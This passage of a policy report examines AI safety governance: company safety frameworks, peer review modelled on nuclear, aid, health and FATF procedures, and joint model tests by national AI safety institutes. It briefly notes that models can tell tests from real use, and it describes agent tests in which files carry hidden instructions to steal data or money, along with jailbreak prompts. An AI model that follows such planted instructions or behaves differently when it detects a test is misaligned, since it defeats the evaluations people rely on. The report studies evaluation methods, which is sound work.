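Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. In these documents a developer explains how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. Most of the frameworks covered weapons, cyber-attacks and autonomous behaviour, but each company had its own scale, so a "high" risk at one had no clear equivalent at another. Meta used three levels (moderate, high and critical), NVIDIA scored models from one to five, and xAI based its thresholds on public benchmark scores.

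The frameworks also typically lacked explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those used in aviation and nuclear power. There was little evidence on whether companies followed their frameworks or whether the frameworks reduced harm, because companies disclosed little and there were no standard external audits. Testing had become less reliable because more models could distinguish tests from real use.

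The UN Panel focused on who controls the evidence. Developers design most of the methods for evaluating their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill, according to the Panel's report. The Panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, standards and voluntary commitments, and found that they rarely measure whether anything has improved in the real world.

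The two reports' agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also worked on the earlier report, as senior advisers. The UN Panel also cites that report for its point about goodwill. Tucker and colleagues add that the UN Panel criticises developers' self-assessment but relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and people close to them, without explaining how it corrects for their source.

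Both reports will need frequent updates because the field changes quickly. The International AI Safety Report has appeared roughly once a year since January 2025. The United Nations (2026) announced that the UN Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the Panel's members can publish thematic briefs in the meantime.

### National plans on a common template

A national plan states which AI risks a government will address, through which institution, how and by when. No international body appears to collect such plans from the national institutes on a common template. The OECD's questionnaire is for companies and other organisations, its database describes policies of every kind, and the Network's members share whatever research and test results they choose. The UN Panel reviewed the forums where governments, developers and scientists meet, including the Network, and called each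 "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The signatories of the Paris Call have promised a public repository, which might fill some of the gap.

Two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, show what a template would add. Arden publishes this plan:

> Arden intends to lead the world in trustworthy AI. Our institute works with leading developers to test their most advanced models for serious risks, including cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Its experts raise any concerns promptly.

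Belmar's plan reads:

> Belmar takes a balanced approach to AI. Our national laboratory evaluates the models that our citizens use most, with attention to cyber-attacks and to safeguards in both official languages. Where a risk is unacceptable, the government will act.

Both countries test for cyber-attacks, but there is little else to compare. Arden seems better prepared, mostly because its officials write with more confidence. Now suppose that both governments have to fill in the same five fields:

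| Field | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Cyber-attacks; biological weapons | Cyber-attacks; safeguards in two languages |
| Access to models | Three developers provide models before release, with safeguards reduced | Public versions only, after release |
| Staff | 40 technical staff, 6 of them biologists | 9 technical staff |
| Thresholds | Cyber: the model breaks into a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Biology: none | None |
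| Who acts on a result | The institute tells the developer, which decides what to do | The telecoms regulator can suspend the model within 30 days |

Given the second row, a low score on Arden's cyber tests probably means that the model lacks the skill, while a low score on Belmar's may mean that the public version refused to help.

The last row shows how the countries could help each other. Arden sees dangerous models early but has no power to stop them. Belmar has a regulator with that power, but its laboratory sees a model only after release. If Arden's agreements with developers allowed it to pass on a warning, Belmar could prepare before the model came out. In return, Belmar could share its tests in other languages, since Arden has none.

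The template also shows gaps that were hard to see in the free text. Arden has six biologists but no threshold for biology, so nobody knows which results would be cause for concern. Belmar has promised to act on "unacceptable" risks without defining them. A year later, the same table would show whether either country had fixed the problem.

Even a number can mislead if the template doesn't record how the institute arrived at it. Suppose Belmar copies Arden's threshold as "30%" but runs 100 attempts where Arden runs 10. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would reach Arden's threshold by chance about 32% of the time, but Belmar's only about 1% of the time. The two countries would often disagree about the same model while apparently applying the same rule. The template therefore needs a field for the number of attempts.

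Governments would also have to agree on definitions. The British institute, for instance, counts its technical staff, while the EU AI Office counts all its employees. Organisations in the OECD's first round had the same problem and suggested a shared glossary. Some answers would have to stay secret, because a precise account of a cyber test might help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. An institute could write "withheld" in that field, so that other governments would at least know an answer exists.

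### Why anyone should believe a self-report

People tend to describe their own work too favorably, even when they fill in a template. Arden's count of technical staff could include every official who has attended a meeting about AI. A developer could describe an excellent safety procedure that its engineers skip when a release is late.

One response is to ask for facts that others can contradict. Developers could contradict Arden's claim that three of them provide models before release, but its claim to work "closely" with developers could hardly be disproved. Publishing the answers under the respondent's name, as the OECD does, lets employees, customers and journalists object and gives researchers specific claims to check. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others. That study was possible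 only because the companies had made their commitments in public.

Readers can also compare a company's account of its safeguards with what went wrong after release, using the databases of AI incidents maintained by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This works only for failures that become known, and many may stay unknown because few rules yet require companies to report them.

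How the collector uses the answers also affects how honest they are. Organisations in the OECD's first round strongly opposed any ranking of their reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. They had an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound. If Belmar comes last in a league table because it admitted to having no thresholds, it will probably invent some the next year. But a government that faces no comparison has little reason to improve. A collector could publish the answers side by side without combining them into a score, so that readers can see both that Belmar has no thresholds and that it disclosed this.

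These replies address false statements better than omissions. A respondent can leave out an embarrassing test without writing anything untrue, and an outsider who has never heard of the test will not notice that it is missing. Officials from another country's institute know what such tests usually involve, so they would be more likely to notice the omission if they could examine the plan and ask questions about it.

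## Peer review of national plans

In a peer review, officials or experts from other countries examine one government's policy or practice, question the people responsible for it and then make recommendations. *Peer Review*, Pagani's paper for the OECD, describes the aim as helping the reviewed state improve its policies, adopt best practices and comply with established standards. Governments already review one another in this way on economic policy, foreign aid, nuclear safety, epidemics and money laundering.

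Peer reviewers need the reviewed country's cooperation at almost every step, and many of them do similar work at home. Peer review differs from an audit, an inspection and a ranking. An auditor compares records with a fixed standard and gives an opinion on whether they match. An inspector has a right to enter and look around. Someone compiling a ranking can do so without speaking to the countries on the list.

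That experience helps reviewers notice omissions, but they also know their own country will be reviewed, which gives them a reason to be gentle. Peer review needs trust, shared information, skilled staff and legitimacy, according to the Australian Treasury's *Peer review in the context of regional* (2019), a speech by a former vice-chair of the OECD committee that reviews economies. The speaker added that neighbouring countries may trust each other more, or may have old grievances that get in the way.

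The table compares four procedures that governments have used for years.

| Procedure | Who reviews | What the country provides | How often | What follows a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Officials from the other parties, in groups | A national report and written answers | Every three years | A record of challenges and suggestions |
| OECD aid reviews | Two other donor countries, with OECD staff | A memorandum, interviews and field visits | About every four years | Recommendations, without sanctions |
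| WHO joint external evaluations | Independent experts, working with national ones | A self-assessment | Every four to five years, if the country asks | Low scores, which may attract help from donors |
| FATF mutual evaluations | Experts from other governments and international bodies | Its laws, evidence of results and a visit | Every six years | Deadlines, then possibly a public listing |

### Nuclear safety

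Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994 in response to the Chernobyl accident, and its parties review one another every three years, according to *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a presentation by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The tenth review ended in April 2026.

For that review, each government had to submit a national report by 1 September 2025. The report described how the country was meeting the convention's requirements and what it had done about criticisms from earlier reviews. Other governments read the reports and sent written questions by 15 December, and the answers were due on 16 March. Delegates then met in Vienna for two weeks and split into seven groups, each including countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Each country presented its report to its group and took further questions, and the group agreed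 by consensus on a written review of the report.

Governments asked 5,481 written questions and received answers to 5,246 of them on time, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). That is a high rate for a procedure without penalties. The review groups recorded 229 good practices and areas of good performance, and 221 challenges and suggestions. Each country belongs to the group that reviews it and takes part in the consensus on its own review, which probably softens the wording.

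Participation was less even than one might assume from the number of answers. Thirteen of the 98 parties sent no report, although none of the thirteen operates a nuclear power plant. Eleven more sent theirs late, including China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets. A third of the parties asked no written questions. Delegates also noticed that the groups judged good practice differently, even though they all had the same checklist.

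A political dispute also arose when Russia, whose forces occupy Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, tried to report on the plant as its own. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected the claim and warned that such reporting could undermine the whole process. The reviewers had no way to settle the dispute, and the president's report included the opposing statements.

### Aid, economic policy and health

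The OECD gives its own staff a larger role in its economic surveys. OECD economists draft a report on a country, and a committee of member governments questions that country's officials before the OECD publishes the report.

Reviews of foreign aid work similarly. The donor government describes its programme in a memorandum. OECD staff and examiners from two other donor countries interview officials in the capital, and usually visit a country that receives the aid. The staff write a draft, the examiners lead the questioning at a meeting in Paris, and the OECD publishes the findings and recommendations. In 2011 the OECD's Development Assistance Committee had 24 members and reviewed five of them a year. The OECD (2011) explained that donors faced no sanctions for ignoring the recommendations.

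Permanent staff make the reviews more consistent. According to *The judgement of their peers* (Jorgensen and Davies, 2012), Karen Jorgensen, the official in charge of the aid reviews, had overseen and taken part in about thirty of them since 2006. Someone with that experience can tell whether reviewers are being harder on one country than on another with the same fault, and can remember what each country promised in its last review.

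The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its joint external evaluations in 2016. Until then, governments had mostly scored their own ability to detect and contain outbreaks, and many had probably scored themselves too high. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa made the problem hard to ignore. A government now asks for a review and assesses itself first. An independent team then evaluates the country with a standard tool that covers 19 technical areas, as OpenWHO's *Joint External Evaluation* describes. Scores for each area run from one (no capacity) to five (sustainable capacity). According to the WHO's *Joint External Evaluation (JEE)*, the purpose is to find the most critical gaps so that governments can decide what to fix first.

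By March 2019, the evaluators had assessed 40 countries in the WHO's African region and found that none had the capacities that the international health rules require. Governments kept volunteering despite such findings. The WHO now counts 193 missions to 126 countries, so dozens of governments have asked for more than one.

Funding is probably one reason countries agree to peer review. A health ministry can show a low score to its finance ministry or a foreign donor as evidence that it needs more money. An AI institute with a small budget, such as US CAISI, could use a critical review in the same way.

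### The FATF and its lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against terrorist financing and money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies extend its rules to a much wider network. The FATF cannot fine a state or take it to court, yet it is the hardest body to classify as either enforcing or only advising.

Its reviews, called mutual evaluations, begin with a study of the country's laws. A team of experts then visits to find out how well officials and banks apply them. The team drafts a report and discusses it with the country before the members debate it at a plenary meeting. The country receives one set of ratings for its laws and another for how well they work.

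The FATF has recently made the procedure faster and more demanding. Earlier evaluation rounds lasted ten years on average, while the current one should take six (FATF, 2022). In February 2026, its members adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore (FATF, 2026). Reports on Canada and Türkiye followed in June, with a further check on quality and consistency before publication. Each country also receives a list of key actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026). A country that has not dealt with its main deficiencies within three years may be named publicly (AMLP Forum, *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk based time sensitive evaluation cycle*).

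The FATF keeps two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their problems and face closer monitoring. Those on the "black list" have more serious deficiencies, and the FATF calls on other countries to protect the financial system from them. For grey-listed countries, according to the wording that Albania's Financial Intelligence Agency reproduces, the FATF only encourages governments to take the information into account when they analyse risk, and does not call for stricter checks on dealings with those countries.

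Banks heed the lists anyway because, according to the political scientist Julia Morse, who wrote a book on the subject, national laws require them to know who their customers are and to look harder at risky ones. Regulators punish banks that fail to do so. Fines for such failures came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches.

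A bank in London or New York cannot easily judge how risky a customer in Panama is, so it uses the FATF's list as an easy and respectable guide. Payments to and from listed countries become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. Local banks, which do not usually lobby for more regulation of themselves, then press their own government to pass the laws that the FATF wants.

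The FATF has no enforcement power in the strict sense, but it depends on enforcement by others. Its lists matter largely because national regulators can fine banks. Regulators never have to act against the listed country itself, because the banks' decisions harm its government. The FATF also has some leverage over its own members, and once threatened to suspend Turkey for changing its laws too slowly.

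A body that relies on others to impose penalties cannot control how severe those penalties are. Morse describes Caribbean countries where four or five international banks used to operate and only one remained, though other regulations and costs contributed to the departures. For a time, no foreign banks were willing to deal with Nauru and Vanuatu. The FATF has asked banks to judge risks case by case and not to abandon whole countries, but it cannot make them stay. The people who lose access to banking in such places are often poor and have nothing to do with money laundering.

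### Do reviews and ratings change what governments do?

The best-known evidence comes from public ratings, which are hard for governments to ignore. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report rating other countries' efforts against human trafficking. Tier 1 is the best rating and Tier 3 the worst, with a "watch list" just above Tier 3. The State Department rated 79 countries in the first report, in 2001, and nearly all countries by the end of the decade.

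Kelley and Simmons tested whether countries rated in the American report were quicker to make trafficking a crime. Using data from 2000 to 2011, they estimated how much each factor raised the chance that a country without such a law would pass one in a given year. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so as countries outside it. The figure was nearly five for countries on the watch list and between seven and eight for those in Tier 3. Even Tier 1 countries moved faster than unrated ones, perhaps because they wanted to keep their good rating. The effect was weakest for Tier 2 countries, which had no good reputation to protect and little to be ashamed of.

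Kelley and Simmons checked whether American officials had singled out countries that were about to act anyway, and found little sign of it. Countries with a poor rating tended to have more corruption and fewer civil liberties, which should have made new laws less likely. Kelley and Simmons still caution that they cannot prove from their statistics that the ratings caused the laws.

The study also measured whether countries passed laws, and a government can pass a law and never use it. The American report is also not a peer review, because one powerful government writes it. Since 2004, that government has been able to cut aid to countries with bad ratings. It rarely did so, and aid alone had little effect on whether countries passed a law, but a warning from the United States still has more influence than one from a committee of equals.

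The FATF bases its lists on real peer reviews, which makes Morse's results more relevant. She compared whether listed and unlisted countries passed strong laws against financing terrorism. In 2009, before the current lists began, about 20% of the countries that were never listed had such a law, and none of the countries that were later listed did. After 60 months on the list, almost all countries had one, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries over the same length of time. She estimates that listing made a strong law eight times as likely.

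The countries that depended most on cross-border banking complied fastest, which fits her explanation. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF had not listed, took longer than some of the countries on the list.

These results show that governments passed the laws the FATF had asked for, but they are less informative about whether those laws reduced terrorism or crime. Morse reports that countries with strong laws have had fewer and less deadly attacks, but she says this is a correlation, since a worried government may pass a law and take other precautions at the same time. Nobody has good enough data to tell whether the laws reduced money laundering.

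Researchers disagree about whether listing costs a country money. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that international banks moved resources away from listed states. When other researchers repeated the analysis with 2,680 observations instead of 656, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, attribute such conflicting results partly to annual data and to banks that react before the official announcement. They used more frequent data and two methods. First, they compared the flow of money into a country around the time of its grey-listing with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been, and found a fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Second, they looked for a sudden break on the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage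 points. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the loss came back. Like Morse, they do not claim that listing reduced money laundering.

The newer study makes it more likely that the cost is real, though far from certain. The dispute matters less than it seems for what governments do, because a finance minister who expects to lose money will change the law whether or not the money would have left.

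Public comparisons can also work through investors, without a regulator. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which the World Bank's ranking of countries by ease of doing business influenced professional investors' views of where to invest. India's government had several agencies work together to improve the country's position. Such influence also gives people a motive to tamper with the results, and the World Bank abandoned the ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data.

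All of this research is about countries that received a public grade. None of it tests a review that consists only of questions, a visit and recommendations, as in the nuclear and aid procedures, so the FATF's record may not apply to peer review of AI institutes. A voluntary review without a list like the FATF's might still teach the institutes a good deal, but these studies give no reason to expect that almost every government would comply.

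### Reviewing one institute's plan

No national AI institute appears to have gone through a peer review of this kind by December 2026. Joint testing exercises come closest, but institutes use them to compare how they test a model, and nobody examines a government's whole plan. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, an early set of proposals from IAPS, discussed standards, information sharing and evaluations as possible priorities for the Network.

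Suppose that Arden, the invented country with early access to three developers' models and no threshold for biology, volunteers for a review. In January it sends its completed template to the other institutes, and two of them, including Belmar's, agree to provide the reviewers.

The reviewers start with written questions, as in the nuclear procedure:

- How long before release do the three developers provide their models, and can they take them back?
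- What would the institute do tomorrow if a model gave usable instructions for making a dangerous virus?
- How many evaluations did the institute begin last year, and how many did it finish?

Arden replies that it began 14 evaluations and finished 11. Its plan did not mention the other three, so the reviewers ask what happened to them.

In March, four reviewers spend a week at the institute. They ask the staff to take them through one finished evaluation, from the first question to the advice given to ministers, and then through one that stopped halfway. They learn that the developer withdrew its model when the early results looked bad, which its agreement with Arden allowed. Nothing in the plan was false, but its statement that three developers provide models before release is now less reassuring.

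The reviewers write a draft, and Arden can correct factual mistakes but cannot delete criticism. At a meeting in May, the other institutes question both the reviewers and Arden. The final report recommends that Arden set a threshold for biology before its next test, negotiate a minimum period of access with each developer, and publish how many evaluations it begins and finishes each year. Each recommendation has a date and a named official responsible for it. A year later, Arden reports on all three.

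Arden can carry out the first and third recommendations on its own, but the second needs the agreement of three companies, which no reviewer can require. In the FATF's reviews, by contrast, what is missing is often a law that the government can pass. Belmar is in a worse position than Arden. A review would quickly establish that its laboratory gets access to models too late, but the developers are abroad and Belmar has little to offer them.

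A public list of countries with weak AI institutes would probably achieve little. Banks consult the FATF's lists because their own regulators may fine them, but a company choosing an AI model has no similar reason to check how well its government's institute performs. A list might embarrass ministers, and Kelley and Simmons give some grounds for thinking that embarrassment works, but Belmar's minister might respond by inventing a threshold.

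### Time, reviewers and secrecy

Almost eight months passed between the deadline for the nuclear reports and the end of the Vienna meeting, and the next review meeting is in April 2029. That pace is workable for reactors, which run for decades, but AI institutes change much faster. The British and American institutes turned three in November 2026, so on the nuclear timetable each would have had about one review. US CAISI's name and tasks have changed so much that a report on it from early 2025 would now be mostly of historical interest.

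Peer reviews would go out of date less quickly if the institutes chose to review things that change slowly. An institute's legal basis, its agreements with developers and the rules on who acts on a result change every year or two, so reviewers can keep up. Particular tests and models change within months, and the institutes could compare those better by running tests together. A country could also be required to send its peers a short update whenever something important changed, such as a developer withdrawing access.

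The second difficulty is a shortage of reviewers. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* points out that the Network competes with many other international initiatives for the time of the few government staff who know about AI safety. Health reviews give an idea of the staff and time required. *Implementing Joint External Evaluations of the International Health Regulations (2005) capacities* reports that evaluating all 47 countries in the WHO's African region, plus Zanzibar, took 360 experts and a little over six years.

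For the Network, though, the total workload would be manageable. If each of its ten members were reviewed every two years, there would be five reviews a year, as many as the OECD's aid committee carried out in 2011. If each review took four reviewers three weeks each, the work would come to 60 weeks a year, or somewhat more than one full-time post shared among ten institutes.

The greater difficulty is finding suitable reviewers. Very few officials can judge a test of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons, and these are the people their own institutes can least spare. They also know one another, which helps with trust but makes blunt criticism awkward. An institute that depends on Britain for test results will hesitate to criticise the British plan. Reviewers from universities or from countries outside the Network could help, if the institute under review was willing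 to let them in.

An institute's willingness to be reviewed depends on what it must keep secret. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. Peer review would test such a policy immediately, because reviewers want to see the work itself, some of which is classified and some of which belongs to developers who shared it in confidence. Developers may also object to a reviewer from the EU AI Office, which can fine them.

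Reviewers can still learn a lot without seeing the most sensitive material. They can check whether the institute set its threshold before or after it ran the test, how many attempts it allowed, whether a second team repeated the work, and how many days passed before a minister heard about a worrying result. None of this would help an attacker build a weapon. The nuclear procedure has a similar compromise on publication, in which all parties can read a national report but a government can keep it off the public website.

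Reviewers could not confirm under these limits that a secret result is correct. If Arden's institute has concluded that a model is harmless and the evidence is classified, its peers can say only that it followed a sensible procedure. Only a second institute with access to the same model could check the conclusion itself.

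## Joint tests of the same model by several institutes

In a joint testing exercise, several institutes run the same evaluations on the same model and compare their methods and results. If their scores differ, the cause is either chance or a difference in how they tested the model. The Network's members have run these exercises mainly to find such causes, and have cared much less about the scores.

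The Network has published three exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later one and had found none by October 2026 (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). After the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, the AI Security Institute announced further guidance, especially on agents, but no new exercise.

| | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
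| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four main models, which the report leaves unnamed |
| Subjects | Maths, reading, multilingual ability | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; hacking | Fraud and leaks of private data; hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
| Software | Moonshot, Inspect | Moonshot, Inspect | Moonshot, Inspect |

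Two papers from January 2026 describe joint tests run in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) covers the language tests of February 2025, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) covers the agent exercise of July 2025. The scores in both papers are out of date, but what the institutes learned about testing is still useful.

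### One maths test, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Their experts met every week to compare notes. The institutes used two software packages, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore, which later became the Network's usual tools. Both put a benchmark's questions to a model and score the answers. The Network's guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), mentions both as sources of ready-made public benchmarks.

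One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Another, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The institutes knew that both were probably too easy to separate good models from each other, but used them because they wanted to study the process of joint testing.

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test, 94.8% in the British institute's and 89.9% in the Singaporean institute's.

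The three teams exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings. One was the token limit, which caps how much text the model may write (a token is a word or part of a word). The other was the rule the software used to pick the final answer out of that text. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The token limit and the method of extracting answers can make a model fail a question it is able to solve. Suppose the correct answer is 18 and the model needs six lines of working to reach it. If the token limit stops the model after five lines, the software finds no answer and records a failure. If the model finishes and writes "$18.00 a day", software that looks only for "18" at the end of the text may also record a failure.

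Singapore's original score implied that the model had an error rate of 10.1%, and the corrected score implied 3.8%. About three-fifths of the apparent mistakes therefore came from the test. An official who saw only the first results could have concluded that the American institute had tested a better model.

After correction, the British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, which is slightly more than chance would usually explain if the published margins are standard errors. The British team had apparently used different worked examples, which may account for some of the gap.

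On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's institute added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The US institute told the model to reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and it scored 82.7.

Nobody had made a mistake this time, but a government that had set a threshold of 80 would have acted on the American result and not on the other two. Which score is most useful depends on the question. The American score is the best estimate of what the model can do when someone works hard to get the most out of it by adjusting prompts, tools and settings, which evaluators call capability elicitation. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would see. NAAIMES later decided that evaluators should always score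 answers in the same way when they compare models, but that how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn.

For two institutes' results to be comparable, then, each has to publish much more than a percentage. The pilot's teams listed choices that can change a score, including:

- the exact version of the benchmark and of the model
- whether the evaluators compressed the model to run it on cheaper hardware
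- the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are
- the limit on the length of an answer
- the wording of the prompts
- the method of scoring

They also suggested that institutes should register their plans before they start testing, and agree on how to report negative results.

### Ten languages and an automatic grader

Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a second AI model to grade the answers of the model being tested. In the language exercise, the institutes checked how well such a grader works in languages other than English.

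The institutes took 699 prompts from three existing benchmarks. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Members produced more than 6,000 new translations. Singapore ran the prompts on Moonshot and had an AI model grade the answers. Speakers of each language at the institutes then also graded them.

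Human reviewers found that results differed more between languages than the automatic grades, which were fairly similar across languages. According to Vij and colleagues, the reviewers disagreed with the automatic grader on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, the rate was 5% or less.

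Most often, the automatic grader had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user had a lock of a named man's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The model explained that the hair needed its root and careful storage, and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The grader accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the details would help the user go ahead.

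These errors matter because the institutes wanted to measure a small effect. The models' safeguards in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. A grader that is wrong about nearly one in five Japanese answers could hide or create a difference of that size, although some of its errors will cancel out.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had only a few reviewers. The right answer can also depend on the country. One prompt about intellectual property concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers noted that its copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything there.

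The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, which the British institute led. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. The members had agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect to read the results, so they spent much less time reconciling code than in the pilot.

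The institutes graded only one run per language, after checking in a few languages that repeated runs gave similar totals. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any model was unsafe or ready for release.

### Testing agents together

An agent can go wrong in more ways than a chatbot, because it chooses tools, reads files and acts on what it finds. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that each step from a model to a larger system adds sources of variation to the result.

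The Network published its joint testing exercise on agents in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Every member except the United States took part. The testers used an American version of Cybench.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of private data. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools in place of real email accounts and websites. Some requests were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group were innocent but risky, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

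Model A, a large commercial model, behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open-weight model, in about 23%. Two automatic graders disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, even more often than the grader in the language exercise had. The automatic graders were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the graders classified the request as harmless.

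The pass rates are hard to interpret because they mix safety with competence. An agent that could not operate a tool would fail a harmless task without doing anything dangerous. Canadian reviewers also noticed that in Farsi the agents often started harmful tasks but could not finish them, because they struggled with the translated tools. The reviewers expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. The French institute recommended separate pass rates for each type of situation.

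The agreed report by Seah and colleagues gives two different figures for Model A's pass rate in English, 57.1% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French section. The two teams may have differed in how they treated tasks that nobody could score. The samples were also small. For one model in one language, a pass rate near 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way from chance alone, so the three-point gap between English and Hindi could easily be due to chance.

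In the cybersecurity strand, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office tested two more models, E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 challenges. Each model had ten attempts per challenge. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see what difference it made.

| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prompt, with extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
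| Tools, by removing either Python or the command line | No significant effect; the agents usually found another way to do the same thing |
| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Temperature | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F hardly changed |
| Number of attempts per task | The result became steadier up to about five attempts, and more than that added little |

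The choice of benchmark made the largest difference. With the standard settings, Model E solved about 68% of the InterCode challenges and about 10% of those in Cybench. In the pilot, the prompt had changed a score by almost ten points, so the testers had expected these settings to matter more.

Chance also affected the scores. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode challenges on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same with 39. An institute that allowed one attempt per challenge could have got a noticeably different score by repeating the test. The number of attempts could likewise affect whether a model met the threshold shared by Arden and Belmar, the two invented countries.

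### When agreement is misleading

In the pilot, the institutes found the fault in Singapore's settings because the other two had set up the test differently. If all three had used Singapore's token limit and rule for reading answers, they would all have reported about 90%. They would probably have taken the agreement as confirmation and not looked for a fault.

Institutes that share test software are less likely to discover its faults by comparing scores. Suppose any institute's test code has a one in ten chance of containing a serious fault. If two institutes write their code separately, the chance that both have a fault is one in a hundred, and two different faults are unlikely to produce the same wrong score. If they share the code, the chance that both have a fault is one in ten, and their scores will match perfectly. Since the pilot, the Network has run each strand largely on one platform,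 which makes results easier to compare but removes some of the protection that separate code provides.

The agent exercise contained faults of this kind. The instructions for one InterCode challenge were to read a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that four attempts out of ten failed as a direct result. Another challenge required a download from the internet, which the test machine could not make, and both models failed it ten times out of ten. Comparing scores would not have revealed these problems, because every institute that ran the same benchmark in the same way would have got the same misleadingly low score. The testers discovered them by reading records of what the agents had done. In the InterCode records, they found signs of similar faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, although a more capable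 agent might have found a way round some of them.

Written accounts can share errors too. In the report's detailed analysis, Model E became less accurate at higher temperatures, but the list of key findings names Model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account for the public, repeats the mistake, so comparing the two summaries would not reveal it.

A long list of participants can also make readers think there were more independent checks than there were. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published reports and found that, in every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. In the language exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, with slightly different computing set-ups. The other members translated prompts, graded answers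 or analysed results, which is valuable but does not check whether Singapore's software was right.

Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any of the exercises. Kenya graded answers in Kiswahili for the language exercise and took a larger role in the agent exercise, writing ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran those tasks and provided the scoring method. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and that Canada and perhaps Kenya may have chosen their roles.

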